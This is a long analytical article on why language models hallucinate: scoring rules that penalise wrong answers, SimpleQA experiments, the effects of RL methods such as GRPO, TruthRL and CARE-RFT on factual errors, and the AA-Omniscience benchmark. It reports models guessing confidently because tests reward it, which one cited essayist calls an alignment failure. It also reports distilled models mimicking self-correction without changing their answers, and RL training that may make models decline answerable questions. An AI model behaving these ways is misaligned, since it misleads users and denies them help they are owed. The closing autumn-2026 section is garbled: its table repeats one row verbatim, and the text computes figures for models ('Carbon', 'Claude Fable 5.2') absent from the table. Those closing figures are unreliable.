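points if it answers. Answering pays only if this is greater than zero, which means that p/(1 − p) must be greater than L. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence level t, the tester sets L to t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The preprint gives 2 points for 75%, which is a misprint that the Nature version corrects.)

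Suppose a model is 40% sure of a date and the threshold is 75%. If it answers, its expected score is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4, so it should abstain. If the model is 80% sure, its expected score is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer.

Some exams for people work the same way. According to *Paper close reading*, the SAT, an American university entrance exam, took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer until 2016. That penalty corresponds to a threshold of 20%, the chance of guessing right among five options. A student who could rule out even one option did better by guessing.

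A tester can also reward abstention instead of punishing errors. With a threshold of 75%, a right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0.75 and a wrong answer 0. A model that is 40% sure would average 0.4 points by answering and get 0.75 by abstaining, so it should abstain, as before.

Penalizing errors is an old idea that researchers had already used in tests of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues' main addition is to state the penalty in the question, which they call an "open rubric". Without this, a model has no basis for deciding whether to give an answer that is 60% likely to be right, and its score depends partly on whether its usual threshold for answering happens to match the tester's. An open rubric lets the same model guess freely in a quiz but answer a question about the weight limit of a lift only when the answer is very likely to be right.

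They also want to add these rules to popular tests instead of creating more hallucination tests. A developer may ignore a separate hallucination test, especially if doing well on it lowers scores on the main leaderboards.

### What happened on SimpleQA

For the Nature version, Kalai and colleagues followed up OpenAI's 2025 comparison of GPT-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini. They ran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, with and without an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit and that the model should always make its best guess.

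| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Nature, no scoring rule given | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Nature, no scoring rule given | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Nature, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Nature, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

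When told to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate than o4-mini, so its lower accuracy without the instruction came from caution rather than from knowing less. With the instruction, the share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but the share it answered correctly rose by only 5.8 points. Roughly one in ten of the extra answers was right, so the model had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have answered wrongly.

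In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple way to reduce errors in four larger models. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. The table shows the results when the questions didn't mention a scoring rule. The figures for wrong answers are differences between published scores, so they may be off by about a point.

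| Model | Right, before → after the check | Wrong, before → after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 7 percentage points, but it also lowered the rate of wrong answers by 30 percentage points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models. When each wrong answer carried a 1-point penalty, the check improved every model's score.

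When the question stated the rule and there was no penalty for wrong answers, the check also slightly improved accuracy. But in that case Kalai and colleagues used a different procedure, in which the models had to answer every question and picked the better of their two answers. The small gain is therefore not evidence that the original check can raise accuracy.

With a 1-point penalty, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question stated the rule. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

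Developers have since paid more attention to wrong answers, but progress is uneven. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Live in the Future reports that in April 2026 GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record of 57% on AA-Omniscience, another test of factual knowledge, but had a hallucination rate of 86%.

### Alexander's "shameless guesses"

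Scott Alexander makes a similar argument with examples from school in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, his 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten. He used to guess on multiple-choice questions but not on short-answer ones. If a history question asked for a name he didn't know, he could have written "John Smith" with perhaps a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. A student could also invent an essay about the cotton gin, with a made-up historian as its source. Most students don't, because the tiny chance of a better grade isn't worth the embarrassment.

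Alexander argues that a language model feels no such embarrassment, and that its training consists of guessing the next word trillions of times. He therefore finds it more interesting to ask why models sometimes don't make things up. He answers that companies reduce the habit in post-training until they consider the rate acceptable. He regards hallucinations as a failure of alignment, in which a model pursues what training rewarded instead of what its users want, and rejects the view that they prove models are mindless.

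Alexander first called the essay "Lies, Not Hallucinations". He writes that researchers who look inside models have found activity related to deception while a model is making something up. He changed the title after friends pointed out that "John Smith" is the model's best guess, so the model isn't hiding a better answer.

Pretraining does punish incorrect guesses, as readers of Astral Codex Ten pointed out, so Alexander is wrong to write that training doesn't. For an unknown birthday, spreading the probability evenly over 365 dates always gives a penalty of 5.9. Putting 90% on one date and spreading the rest evenly gives a penalty of about 8.2 whenever that date is wrong, which is nearly always. Alexander's school comparison therefore fits tests and RL with outcome rewards better than it fits pretraining.

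Another reader doubted that internal signs of deception show a model knows it is guessing. In some studies of human memory, brain activity differed between true and false memories even though people were equally convinced by both. A model could likewise contain a signal that separates guesses from facts without that signal affecting its answer.

### Objections to the paper

Russ Abbott objects that OpenAI confuses fluent language with true statements. In *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*, he compares a language model to a 3D printer, which can make a detailed object but can't judge whether it is fit for purpose. He sees no reason to expect a system trained to write fluently to distinguish its true statements from its false ones.

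This describes what pretraining rewards reasonably well, but it is a weaker argument against changing how developers train and grade models later. GPT-5-mini abstained on most SimpleQA questions, and mostly on ones it would have answered wrongly, so a language model can learn something about the limits of its knowledge.

Wei Xing accepts the mathematics but doubts that companies will adopt the solution. In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, he argues that it would harm the user experience, that users want confident answers to any question, and that working out how sure a model is takes more computing than guessing. The check that Kalai and colleagues tested does take more computing, since it needs two answers and a comparison for every question, but GPT-5-mini often abstained without such a check. Neither the proof nor the SimpleQA results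 show how many abstentions users will accept.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be. A model could therefore answer "I don't know" when the test instructions give the penalty for a wrong answer, but still guess in an ordinary conversation.

*Paper close reading* asks why the leading models hallucinate less than they used to even though their scores on ordinary tests keep rising. If developers were only maximising those scores, guessing should have become more common. But developers clearly care about other things too. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it scored slightly below o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy. The Nature version allows for this, and makes a more modest claim than that test scores determine how models behave. It says that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models and that better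 tests would make further reductions easier to justify.

The same writer points out that errors can also come from the grader. If the person or model scoring an answer doesn't have Kalai's correct birthday, a plausible false date may score better than "I don't know". A penalty for wrong answers wouldn't help, because the grader wouldn't detect the error. Kalai and colleagues mention that AI graders sometimes accept wrong answers, but in their analysis of guessing they assume that every right answer gets 1 point and every wrong one 0.

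### Errors about facts that many pages repeat

The singleton rate can't explain errors about Einstein's birthday or the Egg Festival. When every fact in a group appears many times, the singleton rate is zero, so the theory predicts no minimum number of errors. Errors can still happen, but their cause has to be something other than missing text.

Kalai and colleagues discuss one such case in the Nature version: the titles of books and articles. Invented references have been a well-known problem, even though models should rarely get titles wrong, since a title usually appears in many places, such as the author's website, reference lists and talk announcements. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. This explanation is plausible but much less precise than their account of birthdays, and it doesn't predict which titles a model will get wrong.

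The preprint gives a clearer example of the same kind of fault. When OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. The right answer is 1, and the question contains all the information needed to answer it. But the model receives the word as four tokens, "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

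One reader of Astral Codex Ten suspected that models often know the answers they get wrong, since they usually correct themselves when asked again. Another replied that this is weak evidence, because once a user has called an answer wrong, the model is likely to give a different one whether or not it knew that answer before. Calderon and colleagues provide better evidence that models can fail to recall what they have stored, because they didn't tell the model that it had made a mistake.

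The argument about grading still applies if a model is unsure which of two stored dates is right. If wrong answers carry no penalty, it should state the more likely date. With a confidence threshold of 75%, it should abstain if it is only 60% sure.

A penalty for wrong answers prevents far fewer errors when a competing fact has made the model confident. If a model is 90% sure of a false date, the expected score for answering, based on that confidence, is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it answers and loses 3. Asking twice doesn't help if the model gives the same false date both times. In the SimpleQA experiment, between 9% and 20% of the models' answers were still wrong after the check, mostly because the two answers had agreed. SimpleQA's questions are often obscure, so those figures don't show how common such errors are for well-known facts.

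## What reinforcement learning did to factual errors in experiments

Most recent experiments on RL and factual errors use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers introduced to train DeepSeek's models in mathematics. GRPO compares a group of answers to the same question, so whether it makes a wrong answer, such as a wrong birthday, less likely depends on the other answers in the group.

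### How GRPO treats eight answers to one question

Suppose a model gives eight answers to a question about a minor composer's birthday. GRPO calculates an advantage for each one:

advantage = (the answer's score − the group's mean score) / the standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change, up to a limit on each update.

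If all eight dates are wrong, every score is 0 and so is the mean. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.)

Now suppose one answer is right, one is "I don't know" and six are wrong. An outcome reward gives 1 to the right answer and 0 to the rest:

- The mean is 1/8 = 0.125.
- The standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) = 0.3307.
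- The right answer's advantage is (1 − 0.125) / 0.3307 = +2.65.
- The advantage of each of the other seven, including the abstention, is (0 − 0.125) / 0.3307 = −0.38.

Training therefore discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a false date. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, instead give +1 to a right answer, 0 to an abstention and −1 to a wrong answer:

- The mean is (1 + 0 − 6)/8 = −0.625.
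- The squared distances from the mean are 2.641 for the right answer, 0.391 for the abstention and 0.141 for each wrong answer. Their average is 0.484, so the standard deviation is 0.696.
- The advantages are 1.625/0.696 = +2.33 for the right answer, 0.625/0.696 = +0.90 for the abstention and −0.375/0.696 = −0.54 for each wrong answer.

The table adds two other groups.

| Eight answers | Scores | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
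|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right, 1 abstention, 6 wrong | 1 or 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 1 right, 1 abstention, 6 wrong | +1, 0 or −1 | +2.33 | +0.90 | −0.54 |
| 1 abstention, 7 wrong | 1 or 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 abstention, 7 wrong | +1, 0 or −1 | none | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 5 right, 1 abstention, 2 wrong | +1, 0 or −1 | +0.73 | −0.44 | −1.60 |

With three-valued scores, training encourages abstention when wrong answers outnumber right ones and discourages it when the reverse is true. Wei and colleagues say that every group with at least one right answer discourages abstention, but their formula gives the abstention +0.90 in the first example.

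Neither way of scoring helps if all eight answers are the same, because they all get the same score, whether that is −1 or 0. If a rival fact leads a model to give one false date 999 times in 1,000, about 99% of its groups will consist of eight copies of that date. A model that gives the right date 10% of the time and never abstains has a much better chance of improving, since 57% of its groups will contain at least one right answer.

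### Why training covers so few facts

Because RL questions are mostly mathematics and code, a model gets very little practice on single facts. A typical public training set, DeepScaleR, has 40,307 competition mathematics problems. Even if each were replaced by a question about a different person's birthday, most people with a Wikipedia biography would be missing, and practising one person's birthday doesn't teach the model anyone else's.

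However, the habit of guessing or abstaining can carry over to other questions. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) showed this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* by training four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on DeepScaleR, then testing them on SelfAware, a set of factual questions with no known answer, such as where all aliens are located. After ordinary RL, the models declined to answer between 1% and 16% of these questions.

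Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems made unsolvable, for example by deleting a number that the solution needed. The model earned 1 point for solving a solvable problem or for answering "I don't know" to an unsolvable one. All the training problems were still mathematics, but the models now declined many more of the factual questions:

| Model | Declined after ordinary RL | Declined after RL with 10% unsolvable problems |
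|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1% | 70% |

The change lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 90% to 88% on school mathematics problems and from 55% to 47% on a set of 40 contest problems. Shi and colleagues didn't report how many answerable factual questions the models declined, and a model that refuses 99% of impossible questions may also refuse many it could answer.

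### Experiments in which errors rose

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, a safety report from April 2025, gives results for PersonQA, an internal test of publicly available facts about people. The older model, o1, answered 47% of questions correctly and hallucinated on 16%. The newer o3 was right on 59% and hallucinated on 33%, while the smaller o4-mini was right on 36% and hallucinated on 48%.

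If these are all shares of the same set of questions, o1 gave neither a right nor a false answer to 37% of them, compared with 8% for o3. o3 apparently had more knowledge but also guessed much more often. Willison (2025), who reproduced the figures on his blog, noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of the test. In a passage he quotes, OpenAI attributes o4-mini's result to smaller models having less knowledge about the world. That can't explain o3's result, because o3 got more questions right than o1. All three models had RL, so its effect can't be isolated from these figures.

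In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compared six pairs of models, each an ordinary chatbot and a related reasoning model. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, DeepSeek-V3 answered 53.0% of questions truthfully and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered 45.2%. Other pairs had much larger drops, such as from 36.7% to 6.9% for a Qwen model with seven billion weights.

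But in four of the six pairs, including that one, the reasoning model hadn't been through RL itself. DeepSeek had made it by distillation, in this case fine-tuning on 800,000 worked answers from DeepSeek-R1. This weakens the study as evidence about RL, although Hu and colleagues cite it for the claim that RL often increases hallucinations.

One test asked models which of two answers was correct. The distilled Qwen model scored 11.6%, while random choices should score about 50%. Answers in the wrong format, or some other problem with the test, may account for part of the gap.

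Li and Ng propose three ways in which a right-or-wrong reward could lead to false statements:

- **Unstable learning.** If right answers are rare, most attempts provide no signal and an occasional success causes a large jump. For a model that is right 1% of the time, the typical variation in an update is about ten times its average size. At 50%, the two are equal. Li and Ng write that the variance itself is extremely high when success is rare, but by their formula it is largest at 50%. Only its size relative to the average update keeps growing.
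- **Too much exploration.** To find a rewarded answer, the model has to keep trying unlikely ones, many of which are false.
- **Getting stuck.** A model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no signal to change, as in the example of eight identical dates.

Getting stuck explains why an old error survives RL, but not why RL would add new ones.

Factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO), a proposed remedy, scores the reasoning as well as the final answer. A program compares each sentence of the reasoning with Wikipedia passages supplied for the question. It gives the sentence 1 point if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. FSPO adds the average of these points to the score for the final answer. It also reverses the advantage of individual sentences where necessary, so that training can discourage a false sentence in an otherwise successful answer.

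Li and Ng trained models with FSPO on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 65.2% to 89.5% on school mathematics. It also did better than the same model trained on the same questions with ordinary GRPO, so the choice of questions can't explain the whole gain. However, FSPO needs a reliable passage for every factual training question, so it can't check a birthday unless a passage gives the date.

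### Keeping the model close to its starting point

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT*, provide stronger evidence that RL can cause errors, because they trained the models themselves and compared each one before and after training. They trained only on mathematics problems. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B. A mathematics problem counts as solved if any of four attempts is right. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy on TruthfulQA, with confidence measured by how many of ten answers agree.

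| Training | Mathematics | TruthfulQA | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 41.0% | 48.9% | 0.102 |
| GRPO without a penalty for drifting | 61.0% | 35.0% | 0.210 |
| GRPO with the standard penalty | 51.0% | 48.0% | 0.125 |
| GRPO with the CARE-RFT penalty | 60.0% | 46.5% | 0.132 |

The standard penalty discourages the model from drifting from its original probabilities. Suppose the original model gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the new one gives it 0.9. The penalty for that token is the logarithm of 0.9/0.001, or about 6.8. Such penalties have no upper limit. They help protect what the model learned in pretraining, but they also make it harder for the model to learn new ways of solving problems.

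CARE-RFT compares the new probability with a mixture of 80% of the new probability and 20% of the old one. In the example, the mixture is 0.7202 and the penalty is the logarithm of 0.9/0.7202, or about 0.22. The penalty is still large when a probability falls sharply. CARE-RFT recovered most of the accuracy on TruthfulQA but lowered the mathematics score by one percentage point. Results were similar for a model with seven billion weights, whose accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 56.4% to 41.2% without a penalty, but only to 55.7% with CARE-RFT.

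Li and colleagues also tested the effects of learning from good and bad answers separately. Without a penalty for drifting, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell to 37.9% when the model learned only from above-average answers and to 31% when it learned only from below-average ones. They argue that lowering the probability of every token in a failed answer also damages the parts that were right.

Their measurements conflict with Li and Ng's idea that exploration causes the errors. Without a penalty, the model's token choices became less varied throughout training, until almost no variety remained. Overconfidence fits that result better than too much exploration does.

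### Scoring abstention and confidence

Wei and colleagues tested their three-valued score on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the models on one set of factual questions and tested them on that set and three others. The table gives the average results when the models had no documents to consult. The abstention figures are what remains after subtracting the right and wrong answers.

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
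|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before RL | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Right-or-wrong score | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Three-valued score | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before RL | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Right-or-wrong score | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Three-valued score | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Training with the right-or-wrong score increased both right and wrong answers because the models almost stopped abstaining. Compared with that training, the three-valued score lowered Llama's share of right answers by 5.7 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 42.8 points. For Qwen, the shares fell by 10 and 57.7 points.

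A developer can adjust this trade-off by changing the score for abstaining. With a score of 0, answering is better on average than abstaining if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold falls to 25% with −0.5 and rises to 75% with +0.5. Wei and colleagues tried all three scores with Llama, this time with documents available. As the score for abstaining rose from −0.5 to 0 to +0.5, wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%, while right answers fell from 57.7% to 56.6% to 50.5%. The first increase reduced right answers by only about one percentage point, but the second reduced them by about six.

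*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) rewarded the model both for abstaining and for reasoning from supported facts. A right answer earned 2 points, an abstention 1 and a wrong answer −1. The model could earn up to 1 more point for the share of factual claims in its reasoning that a knowledge base supported, and it gained or lost a point for the format of its output.

A distilled model with seven billion weights was tested on 300 SimpleQA questions before and after reinforcement learning. Wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, and abstentions rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. The model gave five right answers both times, so wrong answers fell because it said "I don't know" to about 60 more questions, not because it recalled more facts.

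Most of the improvement came from the credit for abstaining. Without the reasoning check, 60.7% of the answers were wrong, only three percentage points more than with the full method. With the check but no score for the final answer, 80.7% were wrong. When Ren and colleagues gave −1 for abstaining as well as for a wrong answer, a guess could never score worse than an abstention. The model initially became more cautious but later went back to guessing, and 78.7% of its answers were wrong.

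Training can also leave the model free to guess but require it to state its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model's best guess at a birthday has a 40% chance of being right. If it states 40% confidence, its expected reward is 0.4 − (0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4²) = 0.16. If it claims to be certain, its expected reward is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

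In general, when a model's stated confidence matches its true chance of being right, p, its expected reward is p². This is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so choosing a worse answer never raises the expected reward. Some other ways of scoring confidence lack this property. With the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining in place of the squared term, the same honest guess would earn −0.27 on average, less than the 0 earned by a date that was certain to be wrong and given with zero confidence.

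Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that came with paragraphs of text, often missing some of what was needed to answer. Ordinary RL reached 63.0% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.37, while RLCR reached 62.1% with an error of 0.03. On six other tests, including SimpleQA, ordinary RL raised the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, while RLCR lowered it to 0.21 and had slightly higher accuracy.

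A model trained with RLCR can still give a false date, but the error is no longer a confident one if the model labels the date as 20% likely. An app could also hide answers below a chosen confidence. The stated percentages still had a large average error on unfamiliar tests (0.21), so users couldn't take them literally.

### RL can make stored facts easier to recall

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* that RL helps models find facts they already store. In their main example, a model has to say what medical code 57.95 means. A reasoning model first recalls the relevant chapter, then the group of codes from 57.0 to 57.99, and finally the procedure, replacement of a urinary catheter. An ordinary chatbot tends to name a procedure at once and get it wrong.

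On a multiple-choice test of such codes, DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.1% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.8%. When the researchers instructed both models to work through the hierarchy, DeepSeek-V3's score rose to 71.7% and DeepSeek-R1's to 79.2%. Instructions can't add a missing code to a model's memory, so DeepSeek-V3 must have stored much of what it had failed to recall.

DeepSeek-R1 also did better on PopQA, the set of questions about little-known people and things, scoring 51.3% to DeepSeek-V3's 43.0%. These facts have no numbered hierarchy, but related names and events can still serve as cues, though a birthday may offer fewer of them. Zhang and colleagues varied how many steps a model had to recall in a patent classification system, asking 20 questions at each length. DeepSeek-V3 did better on the shortest paths and DeepSeek-R1 on longer ones.

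The released models may differ in more than RL, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B on PopQA questions that it got wrong and whose subject and answer never appeared together in a large collection of text. They then tested it on different kinds of facts, which appeared often in the collection but which the model had failed to recall in three attempts.

| Training method | Test facts recalled |
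|---|---|
| Before training | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the correct answers | 0.96% |
| Fine-tuning once on the model's own right answers | 2.40% |
| Fine-tuning repeatedly on new right answers from the model | 9.62% |
| GRPO with answers sampled only at the start | 3.37% |
| GRPO with new answers before every update | 10.1% |

Since the test facts weren't in the training questions, the model must have learned something more general about recall. Generating new answers during training mattered most. Learning from wrong answers as well as right ones added little, since GRPO did about as well as repeated fine-tuning on right answers alone.

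CARE-RFT found that learning only from bad answers did the most damage. Given both results, training only on fresh right answers might preserve most of the improvement in recall and avoid some of the harm, but neither team tested both effects on the same model.

The gain was also small in absolute terms. After RL, the model still could not recall about 90% of the facts it had failed to recall before. A larger Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights recalled 7.05% after RL. The collection of text was only a stand-in for the models' actual training data, so the model may never have learned some of the test facts.

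Zhang and colleagues found that distilled models don't gain the same ability to correct themselves. They examined 40 wrong answers from a distilled Qwen model with 32 billion weights. In 80% of them, the model copied the style of self-correction, using phrases such as "wait", but never gave up its first answer.

### What fine-tuning can damage before RL begins

Some errors that appear after RL may come from the fine-tuning before it. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to a model's existing knowledge when it learns new facts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it reliably knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before training.

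Accuracy on the old facts reached 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. When the researchers trained it only on facts it could already state correctly, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Two larger models, with seven and eight billion weights, showed the same pattern.

The damage was worst when new names resembled names the model already knew. Kaplan and colleagues made up cities with names like "Bergadena" and taught the model which country each was in. In a second version, they replaced the names with random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After one million new facts, accuracy on real places had dropped by 39 percentage points with the city-like names but by no more than 4 points with the codes. If the model had just run out of room to store facts, the damage should have been similar in both versions.

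Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model's memory as a set of links between names and answers. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece strengthens the link between Bergadena and Greece, but also the link between Milan and Greece, in proportion to how similar the model's internal representations of Bergadena and Milan are. If the model learns enough facts that link similar names to Greece, Greece can overtake Italy as its answer for Milan. Training can create a rival fact this way even if every sentence in the training data is true. Facts about the festivals in different farming games could interfere with each other in the same way, although no one has tested this.

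The most effective remedy resembles the penalty in CARE-RFT. The researchers saved a copy of the model early in fine-tuning and penalized later versions for assigning probabilities that differed from the copy's. Accuracy on old facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones. Training only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, also protected the old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones.

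The effect was smaller with more realistic data. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 15,000 general instructions and answers, accuracy on old facts ended 7.4 points below the highest level reached in any run. With the penalty, it ended 1.7 points below that level.

### How both sets of results can be true

DeepSeek-R1 did better than DeepSeek-V3 in Zhang and colleagues' tests of recall but worse in Li and Ng's test of common misconceptions. These findings are compatible because a model can become better at finding obscure facts and still repeat popular mistakes more often.

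A model that abstains less can give more right answers and also more wrong ones. This happened to both of Wei and colleagues' models after right-or-wrong training, and it probably explains o3's results on PersonQA. Zhang and colleagues reported only accuracy, so their results can't show whether the reasoning models also guessed more.

Differences in training explain part of the disagreement too. Many of the worst results in Li and Ng's study came from distilled models, and Zhang and colleagues found that distillation doesn't teach models to search for stored facts in the same way RL does. In CARE-RFT, the same RL method seriously damaged factual accuracy without a penalty for drifting, but barely damaged it with the standard penalty.

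A better experiment would start with one pretrained model and separately vary the fine-tuning, the penalty for drifting and the score for abstaining. Before RL, researchers would use Calderon and colleagues' test to sort facts into those the model had stored and those it hadn't. They would then count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each group. If RL improves recall, right answers should increase for stored facts, and if it encourages guessing, wrong answers should increase for facts the model hadn't stored.

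The experiment would also need a larger model. Most of the researchers who ran their own training used open models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, which store far fewer facts than leading chatbots. The KnowRL model had only five right answers out of 300, so it had few to lose by becoming more cautious. GPT-5 answered about half of the SimpleQA questions correctly in Kalai and colleagues' test, so it could lose many more if it became too cautious.

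## AA-Omniscience: counting wrong answers against admissions of ignorance

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, counts right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for the leading chatbots, which are far larger than the models in most of the RL experiments. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's test of factual recall. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. According to the paper, an AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative academic and industry sources.

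Each model answers every question once, in its own words and without web search or other tools, so it has to rely on memory. Artificial Analysis then has a second model, currently GPT-5.6 Luna, compare the response with a reference answer and grade it as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The company calculates two main figures from these grades:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

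net score = percentage correct − percentage incorrect

The net score runs from −100 to 100. A model that abstains on every question gets 0, and so does a model with as many wrong answers as right ones. Wrong answers in effect carry a 1-point penalty, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

### Two models with the same knowledge

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. Suppose two models each answer 55% of 3,000 questions correctly and never give a partial answer. If one has a hallucination rate of 59% and the other 4%, those are percentages of the 1,350 questions that each model did not answer correctly.

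| | Rate of 59% | Rate of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 1,650 | 1,650 |
| Wrong answers | 797 | 54 |
| Abstentions | 553 | 1,296 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 27% | 2% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 33% | 3% |
| Net score | 28 | 53 |

An answer from the first model has a 33% chance of being wrong, not 59%, and an answer from the second has a 3% chance.

The hallucination rate can also rise while errors become rarer. In the first results, from November 2025, Jackson and colleagues measured rates of 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5, although both answered 39% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 therefore gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had a higher hallucination rate, 86%, but it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions because it answered 57% correctly, which left fewer to get wrong.

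### What changed in version 1.1

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience on 27 October 2026. It has 3,000 questions and covers the same number of topics as the first version. The company dropped questions that had become too easy to separate the models, along with the 600 it had published from the first version. It also added new questions and corrected ones that were ambiguous or had errors.

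Models scored an average of 2 points lower on the new version, with a median drop of 0.6. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* attributes the lower scores to the change in questions. The company also published a new sample of questions that outsiders can run. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by an average of 0.2 points.

Artificial Analysis warns against directly comparing scores between the two versions. Even scores within the first version aren't perfectly comparable, because the company replaced the grading model twice, most recently in August 2026.

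### Results from autumn 2026

The table's results for the first version come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Those for version 1.1 come from Artificial Analysis' test page and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The labels "max" and "high" refer to thinking effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Version and date | Model and effort | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, share of all questions | Net score |
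|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1, 30 September | GPT-6 Astra (max) | 63% | 51% | 19% | 43 |
| v1, 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 50% | 15% | 7.5% | 42 |
| v1.1, late October | Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 |
| v1.1, late October | Gemini 4 Argon (high) | – | 4% | under 4% | – |
| v1.1, late October | Gemini 4 Argon (high) | – | 4% | under 4% | – |
| v1.1, 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | at least 66% | 59% | at most 20% | – |

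The shares of wrong answers are calculated from accuracy and the hallucination rate. For Opus 5.5 and Carbon, accuracy is calculated from the two published figures, the net score (S) and the hallucination rate (H). With both written as fractions, accuracy is (S + H)/(1 + H). For Carbon, that is (0.54 + 0.11)/1.11, or about 0.59.

GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy must be at least 66%, because Artificial Analysis ranks it second in accuracy, behind only Claude Fable 5.2, and Opus 5.5 reached 66% at its second-highest setting. If GPT-6.2 Astra scored exactly 66%, a hallucination rate of 59% on the remaining 34% of the questions would mean it answered 20% of the whole test wrong.

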